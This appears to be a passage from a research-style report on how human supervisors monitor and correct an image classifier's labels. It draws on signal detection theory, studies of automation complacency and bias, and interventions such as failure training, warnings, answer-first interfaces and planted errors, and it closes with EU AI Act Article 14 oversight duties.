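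Researchers would need to allow for agreement by chance. If 70% of participants reported checking yellow pictures first, and 70% actually did, the reports would match the behaviour in 58% of cases even if the two were unrelated. It would also help to decide in advance how long a look must last to count as a check, so that nobody can adjust the cut-off afterwards to make the reports seem more or less accurate.

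Own-answer comparison would remain the hardest strategy to verify. Someone who decides on an answer before reading the label should look at the picture first, but so might someone who notices the picture before the text. Hiding each label until the participant has answered would remove the ambiguity, but it would also force the method on people who would not have chosen it.

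## How monitoring relates to reliance and oversight quality

Even a complete record of where supervisors looked would not show how good their oversight was. Two people can look at the same labels and leave very different numbers of errors, and someone who looks at fewer labels can end up with a more accurate set. Signal detection theory, which supplies the terms hit, miss and false alarm, helps explain why.

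### Sensitivity and threshold

A supervisor who looks at a label forms an impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong labels usually look more suspicious than right ones, but not always. Signal detection theory models these impressions as two overlapping bell curves, one for right labels and one for wrong labels. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the curves' centres, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is how suspicious a label has to look before the supervisor overrides it.

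Researchers calculate both from the hit rate (the share of wrong labels the supervisor overrides) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right labels they override):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the supervisor cannot tell wrong labels from right ones. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes a d′ of 5 as near perfect. The threshold c is 0 when it favours neither response and positive when the supervisor needs more evidence before overriding.

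Suppose a classifier with two categories mislabels 100 of 1,000 items, and four supervisors each look at all 1,000 labels.

| Supervisor | d′ | c | Errors corrected | Right labels spoiled | Labels accepted | Wrong labels at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 84 | 143 | 773 | 159 |
| Second | 2 | 1.10 | 46 | 16 | 938 | 70 |
| Third | 3 | 0 | 93 | 60 | 847 | 67 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0.73 | 78 | 12 | 910 | 34 |

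All four supervisors did the same amount of checking. The first corrected more errors than the second or the fourth, but left the labels worse than if nobody had checked them. Reliance is no better than the amount of checking as a guide to quality. The second and fourth supervisors accepted about the same number of labels, yet the second left twice as many errors as the fourth.

The second and fourth supervisors used the best threshold for their sensitivity, d′. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives that threshold as c\* = ln(β\*)/d′ when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, where β\* = (1 − p)/p and p is the share of labels that are wrong. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, β\* is 9. The best threshold rises as errors become rarer, so supervisors who override less readily after the classifier improves are not necessarily getting careless.

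Checking fewer labels can even leave fewer wrong ones. Suppose 200 of the labels have yellow borders and 90 of the 100 errors are among them. If the fourth supervisor checks only those 200 and keeps the same threshold, they correct eight fewer errors but also change about ten fewer right labels to wrong ones, which leaves 31 wrong labels instead of 34. Since nearly half the yellow labels are wrong, it also makes sense to override them on weaker evidence. With the best threshold for yellow labels, 23 wrong labels remain. If the supervisor also checks the green labels, using a much higher threshold, 19 remain.

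An experiment with a real image classifier shows a change in sensitivity without much change in threshold. Ingram, Moreton and colleagues had 74 people go through 160 pictures one at a time (*Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, 2021). The classifier's label stood unless the participant typed a different one. The researchers chose pictures so that the classifier was right on exactly half, and cropped and blurred half of the pictures before showing them to participants. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the average acceptance rates.

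| | Clear pictures | Cropped and blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 87% | 60% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 7% | 31% |
| Average time per picture when the label was right | 13.1 s | 17.7 s |
| d′ | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| c | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Participants had to rate the accuracy of every label before deciding, so they checked all of them. They spent longer on the blurred pictures but did much worse on them. Measuring oversight by time spent would have ranked the two conditions in the wrong order.

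### What each strategy can change

Supervisors override only labels they have looked at, so the number of errors they correct is the number of errors among those labels multiplied by their hit rate on them. The five monitoring strategies affect different parts of this product.

| Strategy | Which labels the supervisor looks at | Sensitivity on each label | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-first checking | Mostly or only the unsure ones | May rise if there is more time per label | Can be lower for unsure labels |
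| Complete checking | All | May fall if time is short | May rise if errors are rare |
| Own-answer comparison | Any the supervisor chooses | Can rise, because the answer is independent | Depends on whether the supervisor overrides at every disagreement or only when sure |
| Spot-checking | A sample | No direct effect | The estimated error rate helps to set it |
| Learning where the classifier fails | Those that fit the pattern | Can rise if the supervisor learns what to look for | Can be lower for items that fit the pattern |

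These effects follow from the definitions and from the experiments on rare targets, time pressure and independent answers. No experiment has assigned people to the five strategies and measured all three quantities.

### Complacency needs a standard

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000, as Moray did again in 2003, that researchers must work out the ideal rate of checking before they call a supervisor complacent for missing an error. A person with limited time who checks a classifier's labels at exactly that rate will still miss some wrong ones. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki wrote that to use the word "complacency" is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor system design may be at fault. Moray used "complacency" only for checking less than the ideal and "scepticism" for checking more.

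The company with 10,000 confident labels pays 5 cents per check and loses $2 per missed error. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a supervisor who checks none of them is not complacent by this standard, because each check would save only 2 cents on average. If 10% are wrong, a supervisor who checks half of them finds about 500 errors and misses about 500 more. That supervisor is complacent despite making 5,000 checks, because each further check would save 20 cents on average.

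Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey instead explained complacency by attention in their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. People with several tasks shift their attention from the automated one to the manual ones, and so miss the automation's failures. The review also defined complacency as monitoring below some standard, but much of its evidence compares people in different conditions with each other, not with a calculated ideal. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while automation monitored the engines. People missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The difference disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task.

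This is good evidence that competing tasks draw attention away from automation. It does not establish that people withdrew too much attention, since an ideal monitor would also check the engines less often if they seldom failed and the other tasks mattered. The alarm experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which people kept checking alarms that were nearly always false, suggests that people can also monitor too much. Those participants lost points by checking so often, so they were sceptical in Moray's sense.

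*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model meant to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model scored how people divided their attention and calculated the most efficient way to do it. Applied to earlier data, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. That could suggest complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is inconsistent with that explanation, according to the paper.

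This supports Moray's point that misses alone are ambiguous, although whether a supervisor counts as complacent depends on the cost function. The ideal way to monitor was the same however reliable the automation was in the sampling model, but it depends entirely on the error rate in the company example. Two researchers could therefore judge the same supervisor by different but defensible standards and disagree about whether the supervisor was complacent.

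Accident investigators often use the word "complacency" without any standard for it. According to Aerossurance, the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005, making it the most common factor. Aerossurance raises the possibility that this was a convenient label. In one near miss in 2015, a team had walked back from a work site without incident while trains were running, so after lunch they assumed they could do it again. An investigator could explain their mistake without calling them complacent, by saying that they treated one uneventful walk as good evidence of safety when a single trial is very weak evidence.

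In a 2012 paper that Aerossurance discusses, Gemma Innes-Jones suggested replacing the word "complacency" with two questions: did the person perceive the risk, and did they choose to tolerate it? One supervisor may skip the green labels because they wrongly believe none are wrong, while another may know that about 2% are wrong and accept those errors. The resulting labels are the same, but only the first supervisor has misjudged the classifier.

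In the fifteen-picture task, the ideal is to spend any remaining time on the green labels. Harris and colleagues suggest that complacency might explain why people corrected fewer errors on unfamiliar animals. This suggestion is therefore testable, but only with a record of how participants used their remaining time.

### Benchmarks for combining two judgments

A standard is also useful for judging what supervisors do after they look at a label. Bartlett and McCarley compared people's decisions with seven ways to combine a person's judgment with an automated aid's. Participants pretended to be geologists sorting a mineral into a blue and an orange strain. Each picture was a field of random dots in which every dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. The aid was right 93% of the time (a d′ of 3), and participants knew this. They saw the aid's judgment for a second before the picture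 appeared, and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

The most efficient benchmark, optimal weighting, combines the strength of the person's evidence with the strength of the aid's. If the two are independent and equally noisy, giving them weights a and b produces a combined sensitivity of

(a × d′₁ + b × d′₂) / √(a² + b²).

The combined sensitivity is largest when each judge's weight is proportional to that judge's own sensitivity, and it then equals √(d′₁² + d′₂²). For a person with a d′ of 2, roughly the average in these experiments, and an aid with a d′ of 3, the combined d′ is √13, or about 3.6. With a neutral threshold, the person alone would be right 84% of the time, the aid alone 93%, and the two together 96%.

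The other benchmarks use less information. The third column gives the d′ that each predicts for the same person and aid. The last column shows how far each prediction exceeded people's actual d′ when the researchers pooled their three experiments.

| Benchmark | What the person does | Predicted d′ | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Gives more weight to the more sensitive judge's evidence | 3.6 | 1.00 |
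| Uniform weighting | Gives both judges' evidence the same weight | 3.5 | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Moves the threshold by the ideal amount after each verdict | 3.3 | 0.69 |
| Either says yes | Answers "orange" if either judge does | 3.1 | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to the more sensitive judge | 3.0 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid at a disagreement 93% of the time | 2.9 | 0.11 |
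| Coin flip | Follows the aid at a disagreement half of the time | 2.4 | −0.27 |

The aid raised people's sensitivity (d′) by about 0.5, but they still did worse than if they had always accepted its verdict. Their performance was closest to the probability-matching benchmark, the second least efficient, and exceeded only the coin-flip benchmark.

They were probably not matching probabilities, though, because that strategy would have moved their answers much more strongly towards the aid's verdicts. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted more flexible models, two fitted almost equally well. In one, people move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. The estimated thresholds were −0.54 after one verdict and 0.60 after the other, about half the ideal shift of 1.19 each way. In the other, each person follows the aid at a fixed rate when they disagree with it, and these rates were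 spread evenly across people from never to always.

The researchers favour the first explanation because they find it implausible that people have no common tendency. The difference matters for supervision because someone who moves their threshold still overrides the aid when their own evidence is strong, which resembles the sensible rule of overriding only when sure. Someone who defers at a fixed rate is just as likely to override when they are guessing as when they are sure.

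People also seem to have ignored the strength of the aid's evidence. In two of the three experiments, each verdict came with a number, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Their d′ rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in those experiments, and by 0.55 in the one that showed only the verdict. They could have done better by following the aid when the number was high and relying on their own judgment when it was low. Changing the display may not be enough to fix this. Bartlett and McCarley varied the format of the aid's cues in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* and found no effect on how much people depended on it.

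Later work extended the finding to other tasks. In the simulated baggage screening described earlier, people's performance was closest to the coin flip benchmark. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people compared two faces with help from a simulated face recognition system. People's performance was again closest to the least efficient benchmarks.

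The aid's reliability also affects the comparison. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The better two improved people's performance. People came nearer to the ideal with the worst aid, but according to *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis on the same question, this is only because the ideal is then close to ignoring the aid. An aid that is right 60% of the time has a d′ of about 0.5. A person with a d′ of 2 could reach only 2.06 by combining their judgment perfectly with the aid's, so a supervisor can look efficient while ignoring the aid. With the 96% aid, the ideal is about 4.0, and the same person would reach only half of that by ignoring it.

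All of these are case-by-case advice on difficult judgments, whereas telling cats from dogs is easy. A supervisor who is right on 99% of clear pictures has a d′ of about 4.7, and a classifier that is right on 80% has one of 1.7. Combining their judgments perfectly would give 4.9, so a supervisor who is already looking at the picture gains hardly anything by weighting the classifier's opinion.

### Inferring reliance from choices

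A person's final answer alone does not show whether they relied on the classifier. Someone who answers "bear" after seeing the classifier's "bear" may have accepted the label or recognised the bear themselves. Many experiments avoid this problem by asking for the person's own answer first, but that changes how the person works. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) instead showed people the classifier's labels from the start and measured their unaided performance on separate pictures.

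The study's 132 participants sorted 256 distorted pictures into 16 categories such as "bear", "oven" and "truck". Each participant worked with one of three classifiers, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. Participants saw the classifier's labels for 48 pictures, then worked without them for 16, and repeated this cycle four times. They said how sure they were of each answer and then saw the correct one. Because everyone saw the same pictures in a different order, the researchers could compare how people did on a picture with and without the classifier's labels.

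People did better with help from any of the three classifiers, even the one that performed worse than they did. They came close to an upper bound that counts a picture as correct if either the person or the classifier would have got it right. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that participants showed no automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's recommendations.

That conclusion rests partly on a test that compared participants with someone who always accepts the classifier's label. Almost anyone who exercises some judgment will perform differently from that. Suppose a person is right on 80% of pictures alone and a classifier on 70%, with independent errors. The person adopts the classifier's label whenever it would correct them, but also adopts a quarter of its wrong labels on pictures they would have got right. Their accuracy is 88%, well above the classifier's, so they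 pass the test. But the classifier has led them into error on 6% of all pictures. Performance close to the upper bound is better evidence, because it limits how often this can have happened.

The result still seems to conflict with the geologist experiments. The researchers suggest that people know how good they are at recognising everyday objects, that stating their confidence made them deliberate, and that feedback taught them when to rely on the classifier. Feedback can't explain the difference, because Bartlett and McCarley also gave it after every trial. The difference may come from the pictures. Some were only slightly distorted and others almost unreadable, so people could tell when they needed help, whereas every field of dots had nearly the same mix of colours. A label can also help someone see what is in a distorted picture. A person told that a grey smear might be a bear may then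 make out the ears, but being told "orange" doesn't make the orange dots easier to count.

The researchers also planned a model to estimate hidden reliance from choices like these. It would use a person's unaided trials to predict how they would have answered alone, then calculate from the difference how often they switched to the classifier's label. For example, suppose a person is right on 60% of very noisy pictures without help, but on only 45% of equally noisy ones when the classifier suggests a wrong label. They probably switched to the wrong label in about a quarter of the cases they would otherwise have got right. The estimate requires that both sets of pictures be equally hard for that person, which is difficult to guarantee if the classifier tends to fail on pictures that people also find hard.

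Other experiments did find over-reliance, including those with the chocolate inspectors and the logic puzzles. In the face-matching experiments, the same group both under-relied and over-relied. Over-reliance seems to depend on how well people can judge the item themselves. Consistent with this, participants in the study by Ingram and colleagues accepted 31% of the wrong labels on blurred pictures and 7% on clear ones.

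### Trust, reliance and the last label

Ingram and colleagues also asked participants after each picture to rate their trust in the classifier from 0 to 100, based on their whole experience so far. For clear pictures, the rating averaged 72 after a correct label and 24 after a wrong one, although the classifier was right half the time throughout. Participants were apparently rating the latest label as much as the classifier.

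Trust and reliance usually rose and fell together, but not always. When the classifier called a rowboat a speedboat, most people replaced the label, yet their trust in the classifier stayed fairly high, presumably because the mistake was understandable.

People who scored higher on a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust machines accepted somewhat more of the right labels, but not more of the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, they had fewer false alarms (rejections of right labels) and as many hits (rejections of wrong ones), which is better oversight. But the correlations were weak, at 0.15 for clear pictures and 0.10 for blurred ones. The reported p-values are also too small for 74 people unless the analysis counted each person's four blocks of pictures separately. Those blocks are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than it appears.

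The effect could also differ with a classifier that is right more than half of the time. A person who sees a wrong label on every second picture has little chance to become complacent, even if they tend to be trusting. Ingram and colleagues recommend testing classifiers of high and low reliability for a related reason, since frequent errors may have hidden any benefit of displaying the classifier's confidence.

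### Measured and inferred links

A supervisor's monitoring strategy affects oversight quality because it affects which labels they look at, and therefore which errors they recognise and usually correct. Experiments with the picture task have measured both strategies and corrections, but the published results do not show how each person's strategy relates to their corrections.

The evidence on the middle steps comes from experiments on other tasks, such as inspecting chocolate and checking code. These experiments did not compare the strategies that supervisors of a classifier describe.

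Final labels alone cannot show whether a supervisor missed an error because they didn't look at it or because they looked and didn't recognise it. Suppose one supervisor looks at 60% of the wrong labels and recognises 95% of those as wrong, while another looks at all of them and recognises 57%. Both have a hit rate of 57%, even though the first supervisor's misses come mostly from not looking.

The 2025 experiment by Harris and colleagues probably has both problems. Participants corrected about 88% of the errors and, judging by their bonuses, changed about 8% of the correct labels to wrong ones. Those rates give a d′ of roughly 2.6. A person who is right on 99% of cat and dog pictures would have a d′ of 4.7, so most participants could probably recognise more errors than they corrected. Running out of time, choosing the wrong menu entry and never looking at a picture would all lower d′, and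 the published results do not show how much each contributed.

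## Changing how people monitor

If a monitoring strategy affects oversight quality, getting people to change it should change how many errors they catch. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning some people to a training session, a warning or a new interface, and comparing their results with everyone else's. Random assignment is better than comparing people by the strategies they report, because people who choose to check everything may also be more careful in other ways.

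Such an experiment can still leave the cause uncertain. Training that makes people check more may also make them more suspicious of what they see, and either change could reduce missed errors. The most useful experiments therefore record what people checked as well as which errors they caught.

### Three steps at which monitoring can fail

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues, in which overseers gather evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in. For this to work, the cues must be available in time, and the overseer must detect them and interpret them correctly.

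Suppose a picture of a cat has the label "dog" and a green border. The cue is available because the picture and the label are on the screen. Ben doesn't detect it because he looks only at pictures with yellow borders. Another supervisor might notice that the animal looks like a cat but decide that the classifier must be right, which is a failure of interpretation.

The framework has no separate step for the decision to look at a picture, which falls between availability and detection. This may be the most important decision for someone supervising a classifier, since a monitoring strategy is largely a rule about where to look.

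The table shows which step each intervention should help if it works as intended. The pairings are inferences from the framework and do not come from Gaube and colleagues.

| Intervention | What it should change | Step it should help |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence signal that separates right labels from wrong ones | Where confidence-first supervisors look | Availability |
| Letting people see the machine fail in training | How much they check | Detection |
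| Warning people to be suspicious | How readily they accept an answer | Interpretation |
| Making people answer first or wait | Whether they compare the machine's answer with their own | Interpretation |
| Planting errors | How often they meet a wrong label | Detection, and interpretation if they get feedback |

Gaube and colleagues also turned their framework into a template for planning oversight, and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for hiring revealed a risk that it would be unclear which of two overseers was responsible. That is useful to know, but they did not test whether organisations that use the template catch more errors.

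### Letting people see the machine fail

Researchers in Berlin tested failure training with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and displayed a diagnosis. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The program logged every click, so the researchers knew which readings people had opened. Participants also had to do two small side tasks at the same time.

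In an experiment by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey (2008), people who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that about 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those people had also tended to accept earlier diagnoses without checking them properly.

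A larger experiment measured the effect on wrong decisions more directly. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students learn to diagnose faults by hand and pass a test before working with the aid. They told all the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and to always check its diagnoses. For half the students, the first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

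| | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary readings opened when the aid was right | 92.0% | 97.4% |
| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The first row covers only the groups that received 20 correct diagnoses. Everyone had heard the same warning, so the improvement came from experiencing a failure. However, the evidence that fewer people followed wrong advice is not very strong. The published test gives a p-value below 0.03, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.05.

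Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew about the contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway. Making everyone open every reading could therefore have prevented at most six of the 11 errors, and perhaps fewer, because some of those six might not have taken in what they saw.

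The extra checking apparently took little time. Students who had experienced an early failure did not take significantly longer, on average, to accept or reject a diagnosis. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and recovered slowly over the next blocks of correct diagnoses, while their checking stayed close to complete. This effect lasted longer than the brief increase in vigilance that the coding experiment suggested.

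People seem to learn to check for the kind of failure they have experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained two groups with the same simulation. During one group's training, the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of ten faults. The other group learned only that failures could happen. During the test, the aid missed two more faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

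| | Heard that failures could happen | Also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

The untrained group seems to have learned much the same lesson from the first missed alarm in the test as the others had learned in training. But the training did not help with the wrong diagnosis, which about three-quarters of all participants followed, with little difference between the groups. Before that, both groups had opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. Earlier work by the same researchers had found the reverse. Experience of wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely when there was no alarm.

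The experiment analysed only 23 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the pattern matters for training people to supervise a classifier. If every wrong label on the practice pages has a yellow border, people might learn to check yellow labels and accept green ones. Trainers who want supervisors to catch confident errors should probably include some wrong labels with green borders and reveal them afterwards. In the spacecraft simulation, people found out about a wrong repair because the alarm stayed on, but a wrong label that nobody corrects stays on the page without any such sign.

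These results appear to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The conflict is smaller if "prevented" means eliminated, because failure training can reduce certain errors without eliminating them. Two of the 44 students who had experienced an earlier failure still followed the wrong diagnosis, and training with missed alarms did not improve how people handled wrong diagnoses.

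### Warning people to be suspicious

A warning takes less effort than a training session, and it is meant to make people question each answer instead of accepting it by default. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested such a warning in four experiments with 131 people in total. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types using rules they had learned from examples. Others judged whether images were photographs or AI-generated.

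Everyone first sorted 216 items alone. In a second session at least a day later, they sorted the items again with advice that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers scripted the advice to be right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks before returning to 90%.

All participants learned that the system was good but could make mistakes. The distrust group also read that the system's errors could be obvious to people, that human intuition was a useful guide to less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the system.

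Peters and Scharlau calculated how much each person's d′ changed between the two sessions. Here, d′ measures how well people told the two categories apart, not how well they told right advice from wrong advice.

| | Distrust instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Change in d′, all advice | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| Change in d′ when advice was right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Change in d′ when advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |
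| Final answers that matched right advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Final answers that matched wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |

The warning did not improve performance overall. At most, it slightly reduced the harm from wrong advice, and it may not have reduced it at all. It also slightly reduced the benefit from right advice, and the statistical evidence for this effect was clearer. Only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes, showed the expected improvement.

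The warning may have made people less willing to accept advice without making them better at recognising bad advice, which would explain this result. Participants working alone had an average d′ of 0.95, which corresponds to about 68% accuracy with a neutral threshold. With such uncertain judgements of their own, they had little basis for deciding which advice to reject. The students in the spacecraft experiment had practised diagnosing faults by hand for hours, so when they became more suspicious, they knew which readings to open and what those readings should look like.

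Self-reported trust had similarly mixed effects. People who trusted the AI system more gained more from its right advice but were hurt more by its wrong advice. Reducing trust would probably weaken both effects. Peters and Scharlau also report in their results section and conclusion that trust fell as the advice got worse, but in their abstract that it rose, so that finding needs caution.

The experiment doesn't rule out that other warnings could help. Both groups had already heard that the system could be wrong, and the difference in wording came only at the start. Peters and Scharlau discuss two studies of disclaimers from 2024. In one, by Metzger and colleagues, a disclaimer before a conversation with a chatbot did not change people's attitudes to its answers. In the other, by Bo and colleagues, a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout reduced over-reliance. A permanent reminder might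 work better than an instruction that people read once, but the studies also differed in other ways, and neither compared these approaches directly.

Telling a supervisor in batch review to "be careful" also doesn't specify what to do. It could mean checking the green labels, looking longer at the yellow ones, or overriding any label that seems doubtful. "Check the yellow labels first and then as many green ones as you can" is a specific strategy, and researchers could use gaze records to see whether people followed it.

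### Making people answer first or wait

An interface can also include cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. For example, it might hide the machine's answer until the person has given their own, or show it only after a delay. Answering first makes people compare the machine's answer with their own, while a delay only encourages them to do so.

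*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations of the AI's recommendations. People can ignore an explanation, but an interface that withholds the AI's answer at least stops them from agreeing immediately.

*To Trust or to Think* reports a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. An organisation that picks the interface its supervisors prefer could therefore end up with one that leads them to miss more errors.

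The benefits were also largest for people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who tend to enjoy demanding thought. Some supervisors may therefore gain little even when the average improves. The researchers call for more work on when to use forcing and how much to use.

The rule also adds time, depending on how many items it applies to. A three-second delay on each of 10,000 labels would add more than eight hours of waiting. Delaying only the labels with yellow borders would add ten minutes if there were 200 of them, but it wouldn't help people catch wrong labels with green borders. In the fifteen-picture task, a three-second delay for every picture would take 45 seconds, but the page lasts at most 18 seconds.

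Answer-first interfaces would also change more than one strategy in batch review. A supervisor who has to enter an answer before seeing each label must look at every item and form an answer independently. An increase in corrected errors could come from either change. To separate them, researchers could add a group that sees the labels from the start but has to mark each one as right or wrong. This group would also have to respond to every item, but would not have to form an answer independently.

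An organisation can also use the answers supervisors give before seeing the classifier's label to measure how accurate each supervisor is alone, provided that someone later establishes the correct labels for a sample. It could use these measurements to decide whose overrides should take effect immediately and whose should go to a second person. This would be especially useful where the classifier may be better than some of its supervisors.

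### Planting errors

Planted errors are wrong labels that an organisation inserts to see whether supervisors catch them. Similarly, airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. This is meant to counter screeners' tendency to miss rare targets and to give them feedback that real luggage seldom provides.

The best support for the idea comes from the visual search experiments described earlier, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased both detection and false alarms. Signal detection theory predicts this result if people lower their threshold when targets are more frequent.

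Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 10,000 items, and a supervisor with a d′ of 3 checks every label. An organisation adds about 420 deliberately mislabelled items, which raises the share of wrong labels from 1% to 5%. The table shows what happens to the original 10,000 items if the supervisor treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and always uses the best threshold for the share of wrong labels they encounter.

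| | Without planted errors | With planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (c) | 1.53 | 0.98 |
| Real errors corrected | 49 | 70 |
| Right labels spoiled | 12 | 65 |
| Wrong labels at the end | 63 | 95 |

With planted errors, the supervisor catches 21 more real errors but makes 53 more correct labels wrong. Planting errors is therefore worthwhile only if missing an error is more than about 2.5 times as bad as making a correct label wrong. That may well be true for weapons in luggage, where a false alarm usually leads to a bag search. For photographs of cats and dogs, planting errors would make the final labels worse.

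The calculation assumes that the supervisor was already looking at every label. Planted errors help more when supervisors have stopped looking. If Ben learns after a page that he missed a planted error with a green border, he has a reason to look at green labels on the next page, and on clear pictures he can correct errors without changing many right labels to wrong ones. But if the classifier's real green labels are almost never wrong, the planted error could mislead him into checking them when he could have been checking yellow ones.

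Planted errors could reduce trust too. The wrong diagnosis at the start of the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues was in effect a planted error, and it caused a sharp fall in trust. A supervisor who cannot tell planted errors from real ones will think the classifier is worse than it is. Telling the supervisor after each decision which errors were planted should correct this, although they might still find it hard to remember which were which.

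Planted errors can also measure oversight without changing it much. Suppose an organisation hides 100 wrong labels in a large batch, and the supervisor corrects 70 of them along with 210 real errors. The supervisor's estimated hit rate is 70%, so the batch probably had about 300 real errors (210 divided by 0.7), of which about 90 remain. The organisation then has to remove the 30 planted errors that the supervisor missed.

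The estimate is more accurate the more closely the planted errors resemble real ones. A truck labeled "cat" is easier to spot than a fox labeled "dog", so a set of obvious mistakes would make the supervisor seem better at catching errors than they are. Planted errors also need the same mixture of green and yellow borders as real ones. If they all had yellow borders, a supervisor who never looked at a label with a green border could get a perfect score.

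### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

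These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028.

Awareness of over-reliance is probably the easiest of these requirements to meet formally, since an organisation can add a paragraph to its instructions. However, Reichenbach and colleagues, and Peters and Scharlau, gave their participants warnings, and the results give little reason to expect such a paragraph to have much effect.

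Gaube and colleagues point out that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into testable criteria. For a classifier, one such criterion could be the share of deliberately planted errors that supervisors catch, if the organisation also counted the correct labels they changed to wrong ones. The result would depend on working conditions as well as on the supervisors. Even a supervisor with full authority to override a label needs time to look at it, and Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output.
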